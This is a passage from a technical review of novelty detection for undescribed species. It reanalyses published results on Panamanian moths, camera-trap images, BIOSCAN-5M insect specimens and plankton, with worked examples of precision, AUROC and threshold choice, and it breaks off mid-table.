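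These percentages are precise enough to recover the underlying counts. The highest recall, 97.46%, is 192 out of 197 images, and the other five recalls also match whole numbers of images out of 197. RP-MSP, a version of MSP that adjusts for how common each known species is in training, detected 192 images of unknown species with a precision of 83.84%. It must therefore have flagged 192 / 0.8384 ≈ 229 images, 37 of which showed known species.

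The same can be done for the likely undescribed moths alone. The paper gives the results as percentages of the 59 species, but the percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of species. They do correspond to whole numbers out of 117 images, which leaves 80 images of named unknown species.

| Detector | Unknown images caught, of 197 | False alarms | Precision | Likely undescribed caught, of 117 | Named unknowns caught, of 80 |
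|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP-MSP | 192 | 37 | 83.8% | 115 | 77 |
| LogitNorm | 188 | 36 | 83.9% | 115 | 73 |
| Energy | 178 | 36 | 83.2% | 110 | 68 |
| RMDS, pretrained | 183 | 26 | 87.6% | 114 | 69 |
| LogitNorm, pretrained | 189 | 36 | 84.0% | 116 | 73 |
| NovelBranch, pretrained | 188 | 35 | 84.3% | 115 | 73 |

"Pretrained" means that the network started from ImageNet weights, and RMDS is a variant of the Mahalanobis score.

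Whether 37 false alarms is a good result depends on how many images of known moths there were. Chen and colleagues report the number of known species but not the number of images. There must have been at least 37, since RP-MSP wrongly flagged that many. If the known species averaged about 1.5 images each, as the unknown ones did, there were about 40. The next table shows how much the number of images matters. Its last column gives the precision of a detector that flags every photograph, and so has a recall of 100%.

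| Images of known moths | Share that RP-MSP wrongly flagged | Precision of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 100% | 84.2% |
| 40 | 93% | 83.1% |
| 60 | 62% | 76.7% |
| 100 | 37% | 66.3% |

With 37 known images, flagging everything would have beaten four of the six detectors on both precision and recall. With 40, every detector except RMDS would be only slightly more precise than flagging everything. Five of the six detectors wrongly flagged between 35 and 37 images, which also suggests a low total. This would be expected if there were only about 40 known images and nearly all exceeded the threshold, but the detectors could also have flagged the same few dozen difficult photographs from a larger set.

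The precision of 84% is therefore not evidence that the detectors could separate unknown moths from known ones on the island. The high recall for undescribed moths is not evidence either, because a detector that flags almost every moth will flag almost all the undescribed ones. The six detectors had an AUROC of only 86% to 92% on the local unknowns, so a threshold that catches 95% of those unknowns is bound to flag many known moths too.

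In the first table, all six detectors caught a larger share of the likely undescribed moths than of the named unknowns (94% and 85% for Energy), and this comparison doesn't depend on the known images. It is weak evidence against the worry that undescribed species are harder to detect than described ones. The six results are not independent, because they come from the same 197 images. The cut-off had also already removed new species with barcodes close to a known one.

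### Counts that changed between versions

The first version says that the set contains 191 images, which can't be right if the set has 197 images of unknown moths alone. The later version gives 197 images and 133 unknown species. Its main text still counts 59 probably undescribed species, but a table caption gives 57 and attributes all 197 images to them. The figure of 59 is probably correct, because it appears throughout the text of both versions and adds up to 133 with the 74 named species. These differences are too small to affect the results, but with so few moths, anyone who reports results per species should recount them from the published data.

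### Does a good benchmark score predict detection on the island?

The later version uses a stricter threshold because the few taxonomists available to check new species can't review too many false alarms. Chen and colleagues set each detector to flag at most 5% of images of known species, then plotted the share of the 197 island images it flagged against its AUROC on the Central American local unknowns. Post-hoc methods with a higher AUROC also tended to flag more of the island images, and the paper concludes that performance on Open-Insect is a good approximation for species discovery in the wild.

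The trend could depend heavily on methods that nobody would use. Of the 26 post-hoc methods in the paper's main results for Central America, 19 have an AUROC between 78.6% and 86.8% on the local unknowns, and two are around 70%. The other five range from 58.2% down to 21.4%, which is close to guessing or worse. A method that ranks most unknown moths as more familiar than known ones in the benchmark will almost certainly fail on the island too.

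Suppose four competitive methods have benchmark AUROCs of 82%, 84%, 86% and 88%, and detect 52%, 48%, 48% and 52% of the island's moths. The correlation between AUROC and detection rate is zero, so the benchmark doesn't help to choose between them. If two poor methods are added, one with an AUROC of 50% that detects 5% of the moths and one with an AUROC of 30% that detects 2%, the correlation across all six rises to 0.97, but the benchmark still doesn't help to choose among the four good ones.

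These numbers are invented, and the real plot may also show a trend among the 19 competitive methods, but Chen and colleagues do not report a separate correlation for them. Their results support using the benchmark to rule out very bad methods. However, a survey team is more likely to be choosing between MSP at 86.7% and MLS at 86.5%, and a trend across all 26 methods doesn't show which of those two is better.

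### CUBE and a second set of results

Tan and colleagues also tested CUBE (Class-conditioned Unknown Boundary Evidence) on the island's moths, and their results allow a better check. CUBE uses auxiliary moths to learn a boundary around each known species.

For each auxiliary image, CUBE finds the known species whose training images are most similar and trains the network to give those species a low probability. Each known species also gets a second output, an "exit" logit, which should be high for moths that resemble the species but do not belong to it. If z is the ordinary logit of the species and e its exit logit, the chance that the image lies outside the species is

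π = exp(e) / (exp(z) + exp(e))

With z = 5 and e = 3, π is 0.12, so the moth probably belongs to the species. With the same z and e = 6, π is 0.73, so it probably doesn't.

After training, CUBE stores the average features of each auxiliary species. It raises a new photograph's novelty score if the photograph is closer to one of these averages than to the known species the classifier chose. CUBE also uses BioCLIP, the general model of the tree of life, to check whether the photograph fits the name of the chosen species. A variant, CUBE-E, adds information about where the photograph was taken.

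Much of the method adds little. The first step alone, which lowers the probability of the nearest known species, accounted for 2.0 of the 2.9 points of AUROC that the full method gained on local unknowns. Removing the exit outputs from the final score did not change the average AUROC, which suggests that they help only during training, if at all.

The table shows the 12 methods Tan and colleagues tested, in order of AUROC on the local unknowns. All use the same type of network. Figures are percentages, and lower is better for FPR95.

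| Method | Local unknowns, AUROC | Island, AUROC | Island, AUPR | Island, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NECO | 79.5 | 84.8 | 3.6 | 36.7 |
| OODD | 82.8 | 78.0 | 2.2 | 40.5 |
| ASCOOD | 83.3 | 81.1 | 11.1 | 81.5 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 88.0 | 90.9 | 5.9 | 22.0 |
| CADRef | 90.6 | 93.1 | 10.2 | 25.1 |
| NCI | 92.4 | 93.9 | 16.8 | 26.2 |
| FDBD | 92.7 | 94.4 | 19.0 | 25.2 |
| NovelBranch | 94.0 | 94.3 | 24.5 | 25.2 |
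| MixOE | 95.0 | 95.0 | 32.1 | 17.9 |
| Extended | 95.0 | 95.5 | 34.4 | 22.8 |
| CUBE | 95.8 | 96.1 | 38.8 | 16.1 |
| CUBE-E | 96.0 | 95.7 | 36.0 | 19.5 |

The rank correlation between the first two columns is 0.96, so the methods rank in nearly the same order on the benchmark as on the island data. The correlation is still 0.96 among the nine methods that remain after removing the three whose AUROC on local unknowns is below 84%, so weak methods do not explain it. This supports the claim by Chen and colleagues much better than their own plot does.

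The agreement is weaker for FPR95, which matters more in practice. The rank correlation between AUROC on local unknowns and FPR95 on the island is 0.79 for all 12 methods and 0.57 for the best nine. Mahalanobis++ is six points behind NovelBranch on local unknowns but has a lower FPR95 on the island, 22.0% compared with 25.2%. Some of this disagreement is noise, because FPR95 here depends on roughly the ten most familiar-looking of the 197 images.

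Small leads among the top methods are also hard to interpret. Tan and colleagues trained CUBE five times and found its lead over the best earlier method statistically significant on every measure, but all five runs used the same 197 images. Repeating the training shows how much the results vary between networks, but not between collections of moths. A lead of 0.6 points in AUROC over Extended could easily shrink or disappear on a different set of 133 species.

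### Why an AUROC of 96% can mean a precision of 6%

CUBE has the best AUROC on the island's moths, at 96.1%, but its AUPR is only 38.8%. The AUPR is much lower because Tan and colleagues tested the 197 unknown images against the benchmark's 18,163 test images of known species, so only 1.1% of the images show an unknown moth. Random guessing would have an AUPR of about 1.1%, so 38.8% is a large improvement, but it is still far below the 100% that perfect separation would give.

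To catch 95% of the unknown images, CUBE has to flag at least 188 of them. Its FPR95 is 16.1%, so the same threshold wrongly flags 0.161 × 18,163 = 2,924 images of known moths. The precision is

188 / (188 + 2,924) = 6.0%

An expert would have to look at about 17 flagged photographs to find each unknown moth, compared with about 93 photographs without the detector. If only undescribed species are of interest, precision falls to about 3.6%, because only 117 of the 197 images of unknown moths show undescribed species.

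This calculation treats unknown images as the positive class, and the table supports that reading. If FPR95 instead treated known images as positive, OODD would catch 59.5% of unknown images while flagging 5% of known ones. Its AUPR would then have to be at least 3.5%, but the reported value is 2.2%.

A team doesn't have to catch 95% of the unknowns. AUPR is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, so an AUPR of 38.8% means precision is well above 6% when the threshold is stricter. An expert's time would therefore be much better spent on the first photographs on CUBE's list than on the last ones. AUROC may not reflect this difference at all. On the island, ASCOOD's AUROC is 12 points lower than CADRef's, yet its AUPR is slightly higher, presumably because it ranks a few more unknown moths at the very top of its list.

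The same error rates give very different precision if unknown moths are more or less common. If s is the share of images that show unknown species, R the share of those that the detector catches and F the share of known images that it wrongly flags, then

precision = sR / (sR + (1 − s)F)

With R = 95% and F = 16.1%, as for CUBE, the results are:

| Share of images showing unknown species | Precision | Flagged images per unknown moth found |
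|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 40% | 2.5 |
| 1.1% (the test by Tan and colleagues) | 6% | 17 |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 170 |

The detector is equally good in every row, and its AUROC would be the same. On a benchmark with equal numbers of known and unknown images, six out of seven alarms would be correct, but in a survey where one photograph in a thousand shows an unknown moth, only one in 170 would be.

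The 1.1% comes from combining a small field collection with a large test set from elsewhere, so it does not estimate how common unknown moths are in Panama. In the field collection, 133 of the 160 species were unknown to the classifier. If a moth camera on the island would record a similar mix, most photographs could show unknown species, and precision would be far above 6%. Precision would be high even without a detector, as the first version's results suggest. In northeastern North America, where the classifier knows 2,497 species, unknown moths should be much rarer and false alarms a more serious problem.

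### Known and unknown moths from different sources

The known images in the later tests come from GBIF, which combines photographs by many people in many countries, while the unknown images come from one team on one island. Cameras, lighting, backgrounds and how the moths were positioned could all differ between the two sets, so a detector could score well partly by recognising the style of the island photographs. Tan and colleagues acknowledge the difference by calling this a "cross-source" evaluation, and they take it as evidence that CUBE generalises, but the design can't separate generalisation from this shortcut.

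Eight of the 12 methods have a higher AUROC on the island's moths than on the local unknowns, whose photographs come from GBIF like those of the known moths. That is surprising if undescribed species are the harder test. The island's moths may be less closely related to the known species, or their photographs may be easier to tell apart from the GBIF ones. A difference in photographic style would not by itself explain the high rank correlation between the two tests, since it would have to help all the methods by a similar amount. A simpler reason for some of the agreement is that both tests compare unknown moths with the same 18,163 known images, so a method that handles those images well has an advantage in both.

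The obvious control is to photograph known moths on the island with the same equipment. The first version included such images from 27 species, and its six detectors wrongly flagged between 26 and 37 of the images. The later version and the CUBE paper report results only for unknown moths. If known moths from the island had higher novelty scores than the same species in GBIF, the difference would show how much of the AUROC comes from differences in the photographs. A few hundred images would be enough to be useful, and the island's known species would be easier to collect than its undescribed ones.

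Adding coordinates made detection worse on the island, lowering AUROC from 96.1% to 95.7% and raising FPR95 from 16.1% to 19.5%. CUBE-E, the version of CUBE that uses coordinates, had done better than CUBE on Australian moths, whose coordinates distinguish them from the known species. An undescribed moth from Panama is where a Central American species would be expected, whereas many photographs of the known species come from other parts of their range.

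### Species that look the same

Some species can't be distinguished from their closest relatives in any photograph. In *The magnitude of cryptic insect diversity in one tropical rainforest*, Basset, Lamarre and colleagues (2025) looked for such cryptic species in 22 groups of insects on Barro Colorado Island. They counted a species as cryptic if its barcode put it in a separate cluster but it had no external features that set it apart from its closest relative. Of 2,006 species, 214 were cryptic, or about 11%. Half of the groups had none, and the share was highest, at up to 19%, in ants and in the family of white and yellow butterflies. Basset and colleagues regard their overall estimate of 11.4% as a lower bound, because they did not study many of the island's most diverse groups.

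The DNA barcodes of the cryptic species differed from those of their closest relatives by 9% on average, six times the cut-off that Chen and colleagues used. Species with very different DNA may therefore look alike, like the moths pictured in the paper, whose barcodes differ by over 7%.

A detector's ability to recognize a cryptic species as new depends on whether the species' twin is a known class. If the classifier has learned the twin, photographs of the two species will get the same range of novelty scores, and the AUROC between them will be 50% however good the detector is. Suppose 10.7% of unknown images showed twins of typical known species, and a detector ranked every other unknown image above all the known ones. Its AUROC would be 0.893 × 100% + 0.107 × 50%, or about 94.7%. CUBE scored higher, at 96.1%, so the island test probably contains fewer such twins than the overall share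 of cryptic species would suggest.

That is to be expected with only 636 known species, because most cryptic species on the island will look like moths that the classifier hasn't learned either. A detector can then correctly flag both look-alikes as unknown. But if only one of them has a name, no photograph will show which one is undescribed. This limit will matter more as classifiers learn more species, because learning a named species can make its undescribed look-alike undetectable.

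The judgement that species are "externally indistinguishable" can also be temporary. *Integration of DNA barcoding into an ongoing inventory of complex tropical biodiversity*, a study of Costa Rican insects, describes hundreds of species that researchers had overlooked until they compared barcodes. It reports that many of them, though not all, can now be told apart by subtle features of their anatomy or way of life that were previously dismissed as ordinary variation. An image detector can make little use of way of life. It could use subtle anatomical features if the image were sharp enough, but Chen and colleagues shrank every photograph to 126 by 126 pixels before training, which probably removed much of the fine detail a taxonomist would need.

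## Camera traps and trapped specimens: novelty detection under field conditions

Most of the benchmarks so far show known species in photographs that somebody framed and focused by hand. Camera traps also photograph known species, but often at night, in motion or from too far away. This covariate shift means that a detector tuned on clean photographs may flag a common moth as unknown just because it is out of focus.

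### How a blurred moth becomes a false alarm

Suppose a thin line across the wing distinguishes one known moth from another. For a sharp photograph of the first moth, a three-class network produces logits of 8, 4 and 3, which give an MSP of 0.98 and an MLS of 8. When blur hides the line, the logits become 5, 4 and 3, so MSP falls to 0.67 and MLS to 5. An unknown moth that lacks the line could produce the same three logits, and no score computed from them could distinguish it from the blurred known moth. The familiarity hypothesis predicts this problem, because if detectors respond to missing features, anything that removes features, such as blur, low resolution or a wing outside the frame, will look like novelty.

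The next table gives invented novelty scores (1 − MSP) for eight moths, each photographed once by a person and once by a trap camera.

| Moth | Status | Clean photograph | Trap photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | known | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| B | known | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| C | known | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| D | known | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| E | known | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| F | unknown | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| G | unknown | 0.65 | 0.75 |
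| H | unknown | 0.80 | 0.85 |

On the clean photographs, a threshold of 0.50 flags all three unknown moths with no false alarms. On the trap photographs, the same threshold also flags C, D and E, so half the alarms are false. Reporting only AUROC would hide most of this problem, because it falls only from 100% to 93%. All the scores rose together, and 14 of the 15 pairs of known and unknown moths are still in the right order.

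AUROC is also unreliable when known and unknown images come from different sources. For the same detector and the same moths, it would be 73% with trap photographs of the known moths and clean photographs of the unknown ones, but 100% with the sources swapped.

A survey team can correct the threshold with labelled trap photographs of known species, which are much easier to get than photographs of new ones. Raising it to 0.75 removes the false alarms here but also means missing F. A convincing field test should therefore take known and unknown images from the same source and fix the threshold before looking at the test images.

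### AMI-Traps: known moths in front of a trap camera

Jain and colleagues, whose curated photographs Open-Insect uses for its known moths, also built a test set called AMI-Traps. Its pictures come from 22 cameras in Quebec, Vermont, Britain, Denmark and Panama. Each camera had an ultraviolet lamp and took a picture every ten minutes and whenever something moved. Regional experts labelled 52,948 insects in 2,893 pictures. They identified 37,105 as non-moths and 14,105 as moths, and could not place the other 1,738 in either group.

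Many of the insects fill less than 64 by 64 pixels. Some overlap or are partly outside the frame, and others are blurred by their own movement. The cameras are cheaper than those most photographers use, and they differ from site to site.

Jain and colleagues trained networks on the curated photographs and tested them on both kinds of image. The table shows the percentage of moths that each network identified to the right species. The curated columns include only species that also appear in the traps.

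| Network | Northeastern North America, curated | Northeastern North America, traps | Western Europe, curated | Western Europe, traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 85.8 | 67.4 | 86.5 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 89.4 | 71.9 | 90.3 | 79.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 91.7 | 76.8 | 92.5 | 82.9 |
| Vision transformer | 87.9 | 77.4 | 89.2 | 82.4 |

Every network did worse on trap pictures than on curated photographs, by about 7 to 18 points. The vision transformer was less accurate than ResNet-50 on curated photographs but more accurate on trap pictures in both regions, possibly because it was pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet.

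Changes in training had even larger effects, which barely showed in the results on curated photographs. For northeastern North America, a ResNet-50 trained on unaltered images identified 89.2% of curated moths but only 51.5% of trapped ones. When Jain and colleagues trained it on randomly cropped, distorted and shrunken images, trap accuracy rose to 71.9%, while curated accuracy hardly changed, at 89.4%. Using larger images then raised curated accuracy to 93.0% but lowered trap accuracy to 68.4%, so someone choosing between these settings by curated accuracy alone would have picked the one that did worse on trapped moths.

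These figures probably understate the difficulty of field images. The experts could identify only 38% of the trapped moths to species, and those were presumably the clearer ones. The remaining 62% can't be used to test novelty detection at species level, because nobody knows whether they belong to known species. The shortage of identified moths is worst in Panama, where undescribed species are most likely. The experts identified only six species among the 973 moths photographed there.

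#### Rejecting known moths

The traps also recorded 16 species missing from the curated data because the regional checklists had left them out. These species could have served as unknown classes photographed by the same cameras as the known ones, but Jain and colleagues removed them before scoring. AMI-Traps therefore has no published result for rejecting unlisted species.

It does give some idea of the false alarms. Jain and colleagues measured how accuracy changes when ResNet-50 may name a moth only if its confidence, the MSP, exceeds a threshold. At 50% confidence, accuracy was over 90% in both northern regions. In northeastern North America, the network identified 71.9% of all the moths correctly. If more than 90% of the names it kept were right, it can have kept at most

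71.9 / 0.90 = 80%

of the moths. It must therefore have rejected at least a fifth of them, and at least 12% in western Europe by the same calculation. All of these moths belonged to known species, so every rejection would have been a false novelty alarm. A team that only wanted reliable identifications might still accept the loss, because many of the rejected moths would have received the wrong name.

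Trap pictures can also cause a network to accept insects it should reject. A survey first has to separate moths from everything else, and the network that Jain and colleagues trained for this was 97.8% accurate on curated photographs but 86.5% accurate on trap pictures. In the trap pictures, it found 95.0% of the moths, with a precision of 68.3%. Those rates imply that it passed about 13,400 moths and 6,200 non-moths to the species classifier, so nearly a third of the insects the classifier received would be flies, beetles and other animals it had not been trained on. Precision rose to 89.8% for insects more than 150 pixels long or wide. Low resolution thus produces both kinds of error, since small flies pass as moths and blurred moths fall below the confidence threshold.

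### BugNet: leaving the species blank

*BugNet* (Grele and Richards, 2026) describes a system for tropical sites where most species have no usable training images. Its classifier gives separate confidence scores for order, family, genus and species. It could therefore assign a moth from an unlisted species to the right genus and leave the species blank.

The training set consisted of 1.12 million GBIF photographs of nocturnal insects from the American tropics, only 2.6% of which had a species label. When the species label was missing, the training target was zero for every species, so the network learned to leave the species rank blank. This is a kind of training on unknowns, although some of the unlabelled insects may belong to the 34 species the network was learning.

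For the field test, Grele and Richards used light traps at one research station in Costa Rica and two in Ecuador. The system found 13,739 insects in 5,000 pictures, and an entomologist identified each one as far as the picture allowed. Grele and Richards counted only names the classifier gave with at least 50% confidence. In the table, precision and recall at each rank cover only insects the entomologist could identify at that rank.

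| Rank | Share of all insects that the classifier named | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 96.0% | 97.0% | 97.2% |
| Family | 58.9% | 92.7% | 85.0% |
| Genus | 23.8% | 86.8% | 72.6% |
| Species | 0.95% | 58.6% | 84.4% |

The classifier withheld names more often at the lower ranks, much as the entomologist did. It gave a species name to only 0.67% of the insects that the entomologist could not identify to species. This low rate is weak evidence that it can reject unknowns, because a classifier that never named a species would have scored a perfect 0%. The network had only 34 species to choose from and had learned to leave the species blank for 97% of its training images.

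The few species names it did give are more informative. The percentages suggest there were about 130, of which 38 were confirmed as right and seven were wrong. It gave the other 85 or so to insects that the entomologist couldn't identify to species. Some of those names may be correct, but nobody can check them from the pictures.

BugNet comes close to meeting both conditions for a convincing test, because the known and unidentified insects came from the same cameras and the threshold was the same throughout. But "unknown" here describes an insect that a person could not identify from the picture, which might be an undescribed species or a common species only two millimetres long. Of the groups that the entomologist did identify, only one family and one species were absent from the training data, far too few to measure novelty detection.

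Grele and Richards also tested the classifier on curated photographs that they had blurred. They report balanced accuracy, which averages recall with the share of correct negatives. At the strongest blur, it fell from 98.6% to 91.2% for order and from 85.7% to 59.1% for genus. The genus figures understate the drop in recall, because with 915 genera the share of correct negatives is always close to 100%. Recall for genus must have fallen from about 71% to 18%. With moderate blur it was about 54%.

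The strongest blur was worse than the researchers would expect in the field, but its effect is a problem for novelty detection because the model can still identify a blurred insect's order but not its known genus, which is also what one would expect from a sharp picture of a new genus. The published figures don't separate wrong names from names that fell below the threshold. Changes in brightness had almost no effect, so a team with limited money should probably spend it on focus and resolution before lighting.

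Size matters for the same reason. Genus-level precision approached 100% for insects larger than about 500 by 500 pixels, but most were much smaller. About a fifth were too small for the entomologist to identify reliably below order. A detector could ignore insects below a minimum size instead of flagging them as new, but this would exclude many of the groups in which undescribed species are common.

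### African and Swedish wildlife

*Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* reports AUROC for unknown classes. It trains one classifier on ten groups of African animals, such as elephants, lions and wild pigs, and another on 18 groups found in Sweden, such as moose, foxes and birds. It tests both on the same unknown animals, except for a few that it leaves out of the Swedish test because they overlap with the known classes.

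The paper says its unknown species were randomly selected from animals that look similar to the known ones. It cites shared spots, silhouettes and poses, and notes that giraffes can resemble leopards in some lighting. It gives no measure of similarity like the one the Semantic Shift Benchmark uses for birds. The unknowns include the hartebeest, a close relative of the known wildebeest, but also ostriches, porcupines and aardvarks, so the scores cover a mixture of near and distant unknowns.

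The proposed method, NCMAgreement, makes two lists of probabilities for each photograph. One is the ordinary softmax output. The other comes from the distances between the photograph's features and the average features of each known class. With n known classes, the method computes

A(x) = (1 − JS) × (1 − H₁ / log₂ n) × (1 − H₂ / log₂ n)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two lists are identical. H₁ and H₂ are their entropies, which are highest when all the probabilities in a list are equal. A low A suggests an unknown class. But blur can also make both lists more even, so the formula has no obvious safeguard against false alarms from poor photographs.

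The table compares its AUROC, in per cent, with that of some other scores.

| Method | African classifier | Swedish classifier |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.1 | 91.2 |
| ViM | 93.5 | 94.3 |
| NNGuide | 92.9 | 97.8 |
| PostMax | 94.2 | 80.6 |
| NCMAgreement | 93.4 | 95.4 |

The paper's text also gives 95.1% for the last figure. NCMAgreement beats MSP by only 0.3 points on the African animals and by four points on the Swedish ones. The Swedish result is harder to interpret because the unknown animals come from the same collections as the African known ones, so the Swedish classifier can score well by detecting an African landscape or a different camera. NNGuide, which uses similarity to the training images, gains five points when the known animals are Swedish. According to the paper, NNGuide does best when known images are easy to distinguish from unknown ones.

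The African result is better evidence, since a difference in source is less likely to explain it. But the test excludes some of the hardest field conditions, because the researchers removed very dark and very bright pictures and kept only those with a single animal. They also report accuracy at a threshold without explaining how they chose it, so the results don't show how many false alarms a new camera would raise.

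Both classifiers also use features from BioCLIP 2, which was almost certainly trained on labelled images of zebras and giraffes. These animals were therefore left out only when the final classifier was trained.

### BIOSCAN-5M: specimens with provisional names

Trapping the insects and photographing them in a laboratory removes most of the blur. Gharaee, Lowe and colleagues (2024), in *BIOSCAN-5M*, describe 5.15 million trapped specimens, nearly all insects, each with a microscope photograph and a DNA barcode. Only 9.2% have a species label, and many of those labels are provisional, such as a genus name followed by a code. Gharaee and colleagues use the form of the label to divide the collection:

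| Their name for the set | Label | Specimens | Species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | established species name | 343,333 | 11,846 |
| Unseen | established genus, provisional species | 53,171 | 914 |
| Heldout | provisional genus and species | 76,590 | 9,862 |
| Unknown | no species label | 4,677,756 | not known |

The unseen species are more realistic unknowns than withheld birds or moths, because many of them may be undescribed. But as with the barcodes from Panama, a provisional name does not prove that a species is undescribed.

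All the photographs come from the same model of microscope, so differences between cameras should not help a classifier identify the new species. *Enhancing DNA Foundation Models to Address Masking Inefficiencies* (2025) reports that every unseen species belongs to a genus in the seen set. On iNat2021-OSR's scale, that puts them all 1 hop away, the distance at which unseen birds and insects were hardest to detect.

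#### Naming a new species is a different task

The usual tests on this collection do not measure whether a model can flag a specimen as new. *BarcodeMAE+* (2026) describes a test in which a DNA model compares 3,396 barcodes from unseen species with 117,991 from seen ones and has to find the right genus. Every specimen the model has to classify belongs to an unseen species, so it doesn't have to decide whether the species is new.

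Models that use photographs are tested in a similar way. *CLIBD* (2024) trains a model on images, DNA and names together, using an earlier, smaller version of the collection. In its test, labelled examples of the unseen species are added to the reference database, and the model must match new specimens to them. This is useful for recognising later specimens of a new species, but it doesn't test whether a model can detect that the first specimen is new.

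*Classifying the unknown* (2023) gives an idea of how much images and DNA each contribute. It used a different collection of insects and withheld a quarter of the species to simulate undescribed ones. The model had to name the species of a described insect but only the genus of an undescribed one.

| Data | Described species, species accuracy | Simulated undescribed species, genus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
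| Images | 39.1% | 35.9% |
| DNA | not given in the summary | 73.4% |
| Both | 96.7% | 81.4% |

DNA did far better than images, but adding images to DNA improved genus accuracy by eight points, so the photographs contained useful information that the barcodes missed. This result doesn't directly help much with camera traps, which photograph insects without keeping them, but a team could use a camera to choose which insects to catch and sequence.

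#### A detector test that the data would allow

BIOSCAN-5M contains almost everything needed for a proper test of novelty detection. A detector could be trained on the seen species and tested on new specimens, and the official test sets have 39,373 from seen species and 7,887 from unseen ones. But a threshold chosen on the validation set of unseen species would then be tested on mostly the same species. Of the 914 unseen species, 903 are in the validation set and 880 are in the test set, so at least 869 are in both. FungiTastic has the same flaw on a smaller scale.

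Gharaee and colleagues set aside 9,862 heldout species for training novelty detectors, and none of these species appears in the tests. But their genera have only provisional names, so they may be less closely related to the seen species than the test unknowns are. A threshold that detects most of them could miss many new species from familiar genera. It would be safer to set the threshold using only specimens of seen species, for example by accepting a 5% false-alarm rate on the validation set.

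Gharaee and colleagues warn that the 4.7 million unlabelled specimens may include unseen species, so a model pretrained on all of them may already have learned from photographs of species that the test treats as unknown. *InfoTaxa* (2026), a study that groups insects without using labels, reports that BioCLIP 2's training data included BIOSCAN-5M.

### Plankton, and the cost of a strict threshold

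Few field studies both take images of known and unknown classes from one source and fix the threshold in advance. BugNet does both but lacks a confirmed set of unknown species, and the first test on the Panama moths did both with very few images of known species. *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition* (2026) seems to come closest. It uses three separate datasets, covering marine animals, marine algae and freshwater plankton, and one of its rules sets the threshold to accept 95% of images from known classes.

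In all three datasets, classifiers that were accurate on known plankton still gave some unknown organisms a known name with high confidence. These errors followed a pattern, so they could inflate the counts of particular known groups. The study also found that thresholds chosen to classify individual images well tended to reject too many known organisms. An invented sample of 1,000 images shows why. It contains 600 images of known species A, 300 of known species B and 100 of an unknown species that resembles A. A loose threshold rejects 5% of the known images and 30% of the unknown ones, while a strict one rejects 30% and 90%.

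| | True count | Count with the loose threshold | Count with the strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | 600 | 640 | 430 |
| Species B | 300 | 285 | 210 |
| Unknown | 100 | 75 | 360 |

If known and unknown images are given equal weight as groups, the strict threshold looks better, because its accuracy averages 80%, compared with 62.5% for the loose one. But the strict threshold misses more than a quarter of species A and makes the unknown species look almost four times as common as it is. The loose threshold gives much better counts because known organisms outnumber unknown ones nine to one.

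The best threshold therefore depends on what the survey is for. Someone looking for new species may accept 270 false alarms to find 90 unknown organisms, while someone tracking the abundance of species A should not. The plankton study chose thresholds by their effect on the estimated community, but how much this helped depended on the mix of species and on whether the validation sample was representative. In some cases, the threshold that accepts 95% of known images was already close to the best available for MSP.

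## TerraIncognita: rare species and models trained on the web

A class held out of a classifier's final training is new to it only if the network learned nothing about that class earlier. Many classifiers start from a network that someone else pretrained, sometimes on huge numbers of captioned images from the web, and those images may include examples of the held-out classes.

Suppose the web pictures include American crows and fish crows with correct captions. To match pictures to captions, the network has to learn some feature that separates the two species, such as a slight difference in the bill. A researcher then replaces the last layer, fine-tunes the network on 100 species that include the American crow, and withholds the fish crow. Fine-tuning never involves a fish crow, but the bill feature is still there. If the American crow's logit is

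z = 4 × (black plumage) + 3 × (American crow's bill)

an American crow scores 7 and a fish crow 4, so MLS can separate them. Without the pretraining, the network might have only the plumage feature, and both birds would score 4. An undescribed species has no correctly captioned photographs on the web, so pretraining is much less likely to provide a feature that separates it from its relatives.

### A precedent in zero-shot learning

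Researchers in zero-shot learning, where a model has to name classes without training images of them, ran into this problem years ago. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, argue that pretraining a network on the test classes breaks the rules of the task, because learning to extract features is part of training. Most methods used features from a network pretrained on ImageNet-1K, and the shorter conference version, *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017), lists test classes that were also ImageNet classes:

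| Dataset | Test classes | Also in ImageNet-1K | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| aPY (objects and animals) | 12 | 7 | zebra, mug |
| AWA (animals) | 10 | 6 | giant panda, leopard |
| SUN (scenes) | 72 | 6 | tent, bridge |

Almost all earlier methods had used these splits, according to *Classifier and Exemplar Synthesis for Zero-Shot Learning* (2018). Xian and colleagues proposed new splits without the overlap. *A Generative Model For Zero Shot Learning Using Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (2017) reports that models had been much more accurate on the overlapping classes, and that every method did significantly worse on the new splits. It includes its own method's 85.8% accuracy on the old AWA split only for completeness, and calls such results inconclusive.

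Open-set benchmarks with few images can have the same error, because they usually require a pretrained network. Lang and colleagues avoided it by training from scratch. To use ImageNet weights, they would first have had to remove the 269 ImageNet categories of wild animals that may overlap with iNat2021.

Overlap with the pretraining data matters only when it involves the unknown classes. In the Semantic Shift Benchmark's ImageNet test, for instance, all the ImageNet-1K classes are known, so pretraining on ImageNet-1K doesn't expose the model to any of the unknown classes.

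### Separating useful features from leaked classes

Pretraining can also improve detection for legitimate reasons. A network that has learned about wing shapes from other insects may find it easier to tell a new moth from the known ones, and a survey team would get the same benefit in the field. To separate this from leakage, one can compare unknown classes that were in the pretraining data with others that were not. The AUROC figures here are invented:

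| Unknown classes | Without pretraining | With pretraining | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent from the pretraining data | 80% | 86% | 6 points |
| Present in the pretraining data | 80% | 93% | 13 points |

General features would account for about six points in both rows, and leakage would account for the other seven in the second row. The first row is the better guide to undescribed species. Bitterwolf and colleagues made a similar comparison for NINCO and found no substantial difference, so overlap doesn't always inflate scores much.

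Open-Insect provides a fairly clean test of general features, because ImageNet-1K contains no moths. Chen and colleagues retrained the Central American ResNet-50 starting from ImageNet weights, and its accuracy on known species rose from about 85% to 89%. The table shows AUROC on local unknowns, in per cent.

| Score | From scratch | ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|
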